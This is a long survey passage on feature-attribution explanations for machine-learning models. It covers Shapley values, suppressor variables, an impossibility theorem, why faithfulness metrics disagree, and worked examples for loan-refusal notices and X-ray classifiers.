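About 15 per cent of patients are diabetic, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A patient with a reading of 140 therefore has a 93 per cent chance of diabetes after eating 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only about a 2 per cent chance after 100 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. A good model must take breakfast into account, and its Shapley values show more carbohydrate as evidence against diabetes. These values describe the model correctly, and a reader would be wrong only to conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

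Martin and Haufe propose calculating each feature's effect while the other features are set by intervention instead of observed. Breakfast is then assigned no importance. The calculation requires knowing what causes what, and the result describes diabetes more than it describes the model.

The association rule also excludes too much. It would reject both features in the earlier example where the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, although together they determine the label. Martin and Haufe accept that scoring features one at a time is insufficient for this reason, but their example, the product of two coin tosses, does not show it, because knowing either toss alone changes the average of the product from 1/4 to either 0 or 1/2.

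Crediting a suppressor is correct if the explanation is meant to be faithful to a given model. A refused borrower could change the model's decision by changing a suppressor in the application. If the purpose is to learn about the world, the credit can fairly be called an error, because a list of scores does not show whether the model uses a feature as evidence or to correct another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same behaviour in simulations with many methods, but acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

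Suppressors also complicate Zhou and colleagues' test. A network can compare part of a photograph with its surroundings to detect whether someone has brightened it. The surroundings contain no information about the label on their own, but they help to cancel the natural variation in brightness between photographs. Some of the 31 per cent of SHAP's attribution that fell outside the altered area may therefore be correct.

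### Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets

A different objection concerns features that matter to the model but not to one particular prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, apply the strict definition from formal logic. Under this definition, a feature is irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction (a minimal sufficient set).

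One classifier used in these tests has three features, each 0 or 1. It branches on x1, returning x2 when x1 is 1 and x3 when x1 is 0. At the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. {x1, x2} is the only minimal set of features whose values guarantee this output, so x3 is irrelevant.

To calculate Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva take the average output over all values of the features that are not fixed.

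| Features fixed at their values in (1, 0, 1) | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1/2 |
| x2 | 1/4 |
| x3 | 3/4 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 1/2 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/2 |
| all three | 0 |

The Shapley value of x3 averages the change from fixing x3 over the six orders in which one can fix the features. The change is 1/4 in the two orders that start with x3, 1/4 in the order x2, x3, x1, and 0 in the other three, so x3 has a Shapley value of 1/8 even though it is irrelevant. The same calculation gives −1/4 for x1 and −3/8 for x2, and the three values add up to −1/2, the difference between the output and its overall average. At the input (1, 1, 1), x1 is relevant because it belongs to the minimal sufficient set of x1 and x2, but its Shapley value is zero. Huang and Marques-Silva also found two classifiers with four features in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero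 while an irrelevant one does not.

Whether 1/8 is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. Changing x3 alone cannot change the prediction, and x3 does not help to guarantee it. But because x3 is 1, changing x1 to 0 would change the output to 1, which would not happen if x3 were 0. Someone who wants to know the effect of changing x1 therefore has a reason to care about x3.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers two objections to this argument, that Shapley values can be defined in other ways and that the classifiers are toy examples. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) answers part of the second by constructing similar cases for regression and for models with continuous outputs. The problem therefore isn't limited to yes-or-no functions, but constructed cases don't establish how often it arises in trained networks.

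A third reply keeps Shapley values but changes the quantity they divide among the features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the fault to using the average output as this quantity, and replaces it with another function of the fixed features. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also redefines the score, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes related measures. As a simple illustration, suppose a set of features has value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values become (1/2, 1/2, 0) at (1, 0, 1) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) at (1, 1, 1), which resolves both complaints.

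Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for some classes of model, including one for which ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Guaranteeing that the unselected features cannot change the output is also a very demanding standard for a large network. If changing a few thousand unselected pixels to arbitrary values can alter the output, a sufficient set has to include nearly the whole picture, and very few pixels count as irrelevant.

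### An impossibility theorem

People often use attribution scores to answer local questions, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the chance of a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients cannot answer such questions reliably for a rich enough class of models.

An example with a single feature shows why. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Each model below connects the outputs shown with straight lines, and the last line continues just beyond 1.

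| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Behaviour near 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | rises | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | falls | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | flat | 1 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, so every complete method gives all three models a score of 1. A reader who has only the score cannot tell whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

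The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. The theorem also requires two other assumptions.

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline has some probability of lying outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. An all-black picture or the training data usually satisfies this.
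- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either of the two local behaviours in question with any continuation made of two linear pieces. Moderately large neural networks with the common ReLU activation can do this for behaviours that are themselves piecewise linear.

Suppose someone uses the score to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the first is present, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

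specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 1. For any local behaviour and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both by changing the model only outside the neighbourhood.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. A value near zero does not imply that the rule had no effect, because the function can rise and fall again between the baseline and the input.

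The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image datasets, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They used the scores to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

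Several things escape the theorem.

- If the model is linear, most methods identify its behaviour correctly.
- If the question concerns a small enough change, the gradient answers it, since it depends only on the model's behaviour at the input.
- Running the model on many nearby inputs answers the question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to ten watermark pixels more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms, if the model's output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

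The argument also applies to occlusion, even though the wording covers only complete methods and occlusion is not complete when features interact. With one feature, occlusion equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, as any complete method does.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) understates the theorem by describing it as the unsurprising result that linear explanations cannot capture highly complicated models. Models B and C are simple, with only two straight pieces each. The paper also proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead of single ones. Grouping would help with interactions such as x1·x2, but not with models A, B and C, which have only one feature to group.

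Integrated Gradients, and Shapley values that replace missing features with baseline values, give an unused feature a score of exactly zero. So if an accurately computed score is not zero, the model must use the feature somewhere between the baseline and the input. The theorem does not rule out this inference, but a score of zero does not show that the feature is unused.

### Which kind of unimportance each test checks

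These tests all call some feature unimportant, but in most of them changing the feature could still change the model's output.

| Test | What makes the feature unimportant | Can changing it change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise columns in artificial data | It carries no information about the label | Yes, if the network learned from noise |
| Pasted objects | It matters less to this network than to another | Yes |
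| Random labels with a planted clue | It lies outside the area that contains the clue | Yes, if it helps to cancel noise |
| Suppressor variable | It has no association with the label by itself | Yes |
| Minimal sufficient sets | It does not help to guarantee this prediction | Only if other features change too |
| Local questions | The output is flat close to this input | Yes, with a larger change |
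| Feature absent from a hand-built model | The formula does not contain it | No |

Only the last row, the hand-built model, has features that are unused in the strict sense. This makes it the cleanest check for false credit, and even in the three-feature worked example, a minimiser of INFD can credit x3. But a hand-built model is also the least like an ordinary network, in which few features are likely to be completely unused.

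Failure on a planted case is better evidence of how a method will perform elsewhere than success is. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This is reasonable when the failure has a general cause, such as Guided Backpropagation's tendency to trace edges in any network. A pass may not extend to real data, because planted clues usually occupy one known area and have no substitutes, while the evidence in a real photograph or review is spread out and redundant. SHAP's results also varied with the kind of alteration within a single study, so a good score on watermarks would not justify trusting it to find a change of hue.

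Planted features are probably most useful for testing an explanation method in advance. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before applying a method to the real model, developers train models that must use a known feature and check that the method finds it. A hospital worried about watermarks on X-rays could plant watermarks in its own X-rays and train the same kind of network on them. This test would show whether the method can detect reliance on watermarks in that setting, but it could not reveal a fault that nobody had thought to plant.

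## Why faithfulness metrics disagree, and how to choose one

Few real models have planted features, so developers usually rely on fidelity metrics. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that had each introduced a metric for explanations or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups, of which 18 measure fidelity directly and three measure it partly. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with known or annotated answers. The next largest, with 75, uses the explanation to decide which features to perturb.

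Dembinsky and colleagues found no generally accepted way to measure fidelity, and few metrics have a threshold for a good score. They ran no experiments, so evidence on how often the metrics conflict has to come from other studies.

### Does a metric agree with itself?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. They treated each picture as a rater that ranks several explanation methods. If a metric is reliable, different pictures should produce similar rankings. Krippendorff's alpha measures this:

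α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues scored four explanation methods on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a network that was 86 per cent accurate. They measured the average drop in output over 100 pixel replacements, starting with either the most or the least relevant pixels. They also computed the correlation between pixels' scores and the drops in output from replacing those pixels one at a time. The table gives alpha for each metric.

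| Metric | Average colour as replacement | Random colours as replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha in the study, 0.48, came from adding an edge detector to the comparison. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on the network, so most-relevant-first removal fairly consistently ranked it low.

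The scores averaged over all the pictures were precise, but the ranking of the methods depended on the details of the test. When the most relevant features were removed first, gradient × input ranked first if they were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first if they were replaced with random colours. Removing the least relevant features first put gradient × input last and favoured the edge detector.

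Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for this reversal. An edge detector gives low scores to large blocks of plain colour, and replacing these blocks loses little information. Gradient × input and SHAP give negative scores to evidence against the predicted class, so removing the lowest-scored pixels first starts with pixels that matter. ROAR has a similar problem with negative scores.

A low alpha does not prove the metric is at fault, since the methods might be nearly tied or the best method might really vary from picture to picture. But neither possibility explains why changing the replacement colour changed which method scored best, because the network, pictures and explanations stayed the same. The study covers only one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration of what can go wrong. It suggests that a metric can be precise enough to compare methods on average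 and still be a poor guide to a single explanation, such as the one a refused borrower receives.

### Telling real explanations from random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, first use four methods to explain a classifier's prediction for a film-review sentence, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The sufficiency metric ranks single-word removal first and LIME last. These two methods swap places when ranked by the share of words one must delete to change the prediction.

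To decide which metrics to trust, they measured each metric's "diagnosticity", the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Nobody knows which explanation of a real network is more faithful, so they paired explanations from established methods with random attribution scores and assumed that the random ones were less faithful. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a convolutional network. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that each metric ordered correctly and the number of model runs it needs per explanation.

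| Metric | BERT | Convolutional | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity (output tracks importance as words return) | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation with single-word removals | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the verdict changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the verdict | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

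The last row looks poor mainly because Chan and colleagues count ties as failures. Deleting one word seldom changes the model's predicted class, so both explanations usually get the same score.

Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These two metrics need less computation than monotonicity, which is a good reason to prefer them, but their lead in accuracy is not secure. Comprehensiveness did best in three of the six combinations and monotonicity in the other three. Chan and colleagues also prove that their estimate can be wrong by as much as the chance that a "real" explanation is no better than its random partner. If that chance were 5 per cent, the possible error would exceed the gap between the top three metrics.

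The percentages also vary between studies. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) applies the same test to normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which scored 39.4 and 34.9 per cent. Softened versions, which account for the size of each importance score, reached 52.9 and 46.2 per cent. The results varied more between tasks than between explanation methods, so a metric that does well on film reviews may do worse on news.

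Beating random scores is also easier than ranking two serious methods. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the test to written explanations and edits the language model, which gives researchers a firmer basis for deciding which explanation is faithful. Metrics for written explanations also conflict. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two of them gave opposite results on 48 per cent of cases from a dataset of common-sense questions, averaged over four language models, which is about as often as two coin tosses would disagree.

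### A proof that three metrics can reverse one another

These experiments don't show whether better measurement would remove the disagreement, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that it would not for INFD, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For each pair of these metrics, they find two explanations of the same output that the metrics rank in opposite orders, even with exact scores.

The model has four features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing x1, x2, x3 or x4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The proof also needs the outputs for four pairs of features.

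| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 7 |
| x3 and x4 | 6 |
| x1 and x4 | 5 |

Three explanations compete, and each selects its two highest-scoring features. INFD uses single-feature removals here.

| Explanation | Selects | INFD (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | x1, x2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
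| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | x2, x3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | x3, x4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

B has better sufficiency than C because keeping only B's features gives an output of 7, while keeping only C's gives 6. C has better comprehensiveness because removing its features leaves x1 and x2, which produce only 1, while removing B's leaves x1 and x4, which produce 5.

Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it ranks last on the other two metrics. Removing x1 has a large effect because x1 interacts with the other features, but x1 contributes almost nothing when x2 is the only other feature present.

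The proof shows that reversals are possible but does not show that they are common. The example is not especially strange, though. In it, adding a feature never lowers the output, so the reversals do not depend on features that cancel each other out.

### What a metric has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues describe a metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

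| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFD | Random perturbations | The drop matches the prediction | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets removed | Bigger drops for higher total scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | A large drop | One comparison |
| Samek and colleagues' removal curve | Top regions removed in growing sets | A large drop | Average |
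| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to top features | A large change in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | A high output | One comparison |
| Insertion curve | Top pixels restored in growing sets | A high output | Average |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | A small change in either direction | Average |

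Some conflicts are easy to predict from the table. Removing a feature that counts strongly against the predicted class raises that class's score, so ranking the feature as important looks right under a metric that rewards any large change, but wrong under one that rewards only drops.

Metrics could disagree because researchers have different concepts of faithfulness, because they make one shared concept precise in different ways, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight metrics differ mainly in how they make a shared concept precise. All eight check a claim against the model's outputs, but the claims differ. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, neither taking more samples nor searching for the true definition will resolve the disagreement.

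Their argument is convincing for these eight metrics, but partly because of which metrics were selected. The three-part form covers only tests that run a fixed model on altered inputs. It excludes ROAR, which trains new models, and would also exclude the retrained approximator that Liang and colleagues used to test AIL. Someone who thinks faithfulness concerns a network's internal computation has a different concept, which no metric in the table measures. Measurement error also matters, as Tomsett and colleagues' replacement colours show.

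### The reasons for a refused loan

If the right metric depends on the claim, the setting should help us choose the metric. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse. Under the official interpretation of the rules, a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, but it need not explain how a factor hurt the applicant or use any particular method to choose the reasons.

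Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing such notices.

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

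Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to choosing the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation. They then ask whether the setting justifies its choices.

The purpose of the notice largely determines which reference profile to use. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and the law is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short. Both are reasons to choose a reference close to the approval threshold. One of the regulators' examples also compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

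Knowing the setting is not enough to decide how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability), but only when they occur together. Past missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so the four features get 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, and a notice that lists the two largest reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high use would remove the full 4. If the high use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

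The last two columns below add comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Shanklin and colleagues do not calculate for this example. The reference has none of the four problems, so the applicant's log-odds are 9.5 higher than the reference's.

| Notice | Average Shapley value (high is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | **2.75** | 5.5 | **4** |
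| Missed payments, high use | 2.5 | **7** | 6.5 |
| Short history, high use | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

The second notice is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix, while the first is more useful to one who wants to know which two problems would count most on their own. The law calls for the "principal reasons" without specifying which of these is meant.

Testing each factor alone would not always work either. If two factors trigger the same penalty, neither would get any credit, as with the two features in max(x1, x2). Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions, and they do not examine the procedure's other two choices, which are what counts as agreement and how to combine the results.

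### Importance and direction inside a language model

The size and direction of a feature's effect are also separate claims. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested both on features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and explained the probe with SHAP.

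They then raised each of 116 features inside the language model and recorded how the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word changed. For a linear probe, the rank correlation between SHAP values and these changes was 0.256 for importance, which ignores signs, and −0.054 for direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's own weights showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.096 for importance and 0.410 for direction.

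A low correlation between SHAP values and intervention effects is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because the SHAP values explain the probe while the interventions test the language model. For a linear probe, SHAP gives each feature its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its background average, which describes the probe exactly. The low correlation could therefore mean that the probe and the language model use the features differently.

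The way Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the values also works against direction. They averaged each feature's signed SHAP value over 2,000 sentences, which gives

weight × (average over the 2,000 sentences − average over 100 background sentences).

Both samples come from the same dataset, so the size and sign of the difference in brackets are mostly sampling noise. One would expect a direction score near zero even if SHAP were right about every sentence. Their results for single sentences fit this reading. Among features active in the sentence, the average correlation for direction was 0.144 with that sentence's own SHAP values and −0.311 with the averaged ones.

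With a non-linear probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but none of them predicted the direction of the interventions' effects. Agreement between explanation methods is therefore poor evidence that they are faithful.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to add or delete sentiment, and checked whether attributions picked out the features whose activity had changed. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. SHAP would therefore have passed a test that only added sentiment and failed one that only deleted it.

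### Three positions on choosing a metric

Chan and colleagues take the view that some metrics can be shown to be best. This would give the field a common standard, without which researchers can report whichever metric favours their method. Contests between metrics are also easy to run and repeat. But a contest needs pairs of explanations whose correct order is known, and in the four-feature example the correct order depends on which claim is being made. Comprehensiveness may well be the best general detector of random explanations, but that doesn't make it the right metric for a loan notice.

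Shanklin and colleagues hold that the choice depends on the use. This explains why exact metrics can conflict, and the loan case shows that a setting can rule out some choices. The weakness is that this view leaves room for discretion. Nothing in the three-part description would stop a lender from picking the reading of "principal reasons" that makes its notices look best, though the lender would have to state its choice, which a regulator could then challenge.

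Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, conclude that **current metrics are too unreliable for real use**. They trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial pictures and derived explanations from the trees themselves, which they regarded as perfectly faithful. None of the four metrics they tested, including infidelity, gave these explanations a perfect score, and the best was 30 per cent off.

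However, an explanation can identify the right features and still make wrong predictions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues assigned importance to the pixels on the tree's path to its answer based on impurity, which measures how mixed the training examples are at each split. These scores are not predictions of what happens when a pixel changes. In the tree for the worked example, f(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x2, suppose each feature's score is the reduction in the output's variance at the split on that feature. The scores are then about (1.56, 0.25, 0). They identify exactly the right features in the right order, but the actual drops from single removals are (3, 1, 0). The INFD is therefore about 0.88, which correctly reflects the scores' failure to predict the drops.

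The experiment therefore does not show that the metrics are useless, but Tomsett and colleagues' results still support caution. It makes sense to choose the claim according to its use, and then to look for the reliability evidence that the other two positions require. Fitting the purpose does not make a metric trustworthy if its result changes with the replacement colour.

### A worked choice: finding a spurious feature

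Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as a marker in the corner of the picture. If the hospital already suspects the marker, it can change the marker and run the model again, without using an explanation method. Explanations are useful when nobody knows what to suspect, so the hospital has to choose a method that would reveal an irrelevant feature nobody had thought to test.

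The hospital needs to test whether the selected regions are the ones this model's output depends on. This rules out ROAR and the AIL objective, because neither tests what this particular model uses. INFD tests the exact sizes of the scores, which is more than the hospital needs.

One reasonable design is as follows.

1. **Perturbation.** Divide each X-ray into 100 squares. Replace five squares at a time with the same squares from randomly chosen X-rays of other patients, and average over several donors. Real replacements look more ordinary than grey patches. Choosing donors at random also avoids a problem with generative filling, which might restore the marker from its surroundings.
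2. **Score for the selected squares.** Replace the five highest-scoring squares and record the change in log-odds, ignoring its sign. A large change is good.
3. **Score for the unselected squares.** Divide the other 95 squares into 19 random batches of five, replace each batch in turn, and record the largest change. A small value is good. An average would hide a single important square among many unimportant ones.
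4. **Random baseline.** Shift the explanation's own pattern of five squares to 100 random positions and compute both scores for each. This keeps the number and arrangement of the squares the same, so clumped selections gain no advantage.

Suppose the marker fills one square and adds 3 to the log-odds, four lung squares add 0.5 each, and the other squares add nothing. Suppose also that replacing a square removes its contribution.

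| Selection | Change from selected squares | Largest change from an unselected batch |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and four lung squares | 5 | 0 |
| Four lung squares and one blank | 2 | 3 |
| Five random squares, on average | 0.25 | about 3 |

The second selection scores eight times better than the random baseline on the selected squares and looks medically sensible, but it misses the feature the hospital most needs to find. The only sign of this is the score for the unselected squares, which is no better than random.

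The hospital should settle on this design before it compares any methods, then repeat the comparison with a second kind of replacement, such as values interpolated from neighbouring pixels. If the ranking of the methods changes, it should report both rankings. It should also report how much each method's score varies across X-rays, since a method with a good average may miss the marker in many of them.

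Batches of five can still miss redundant evidence, such as a marker and a picture border that each identify the hospital. Larger batches would catch more of these cases but make the pictures less like real X-rays.
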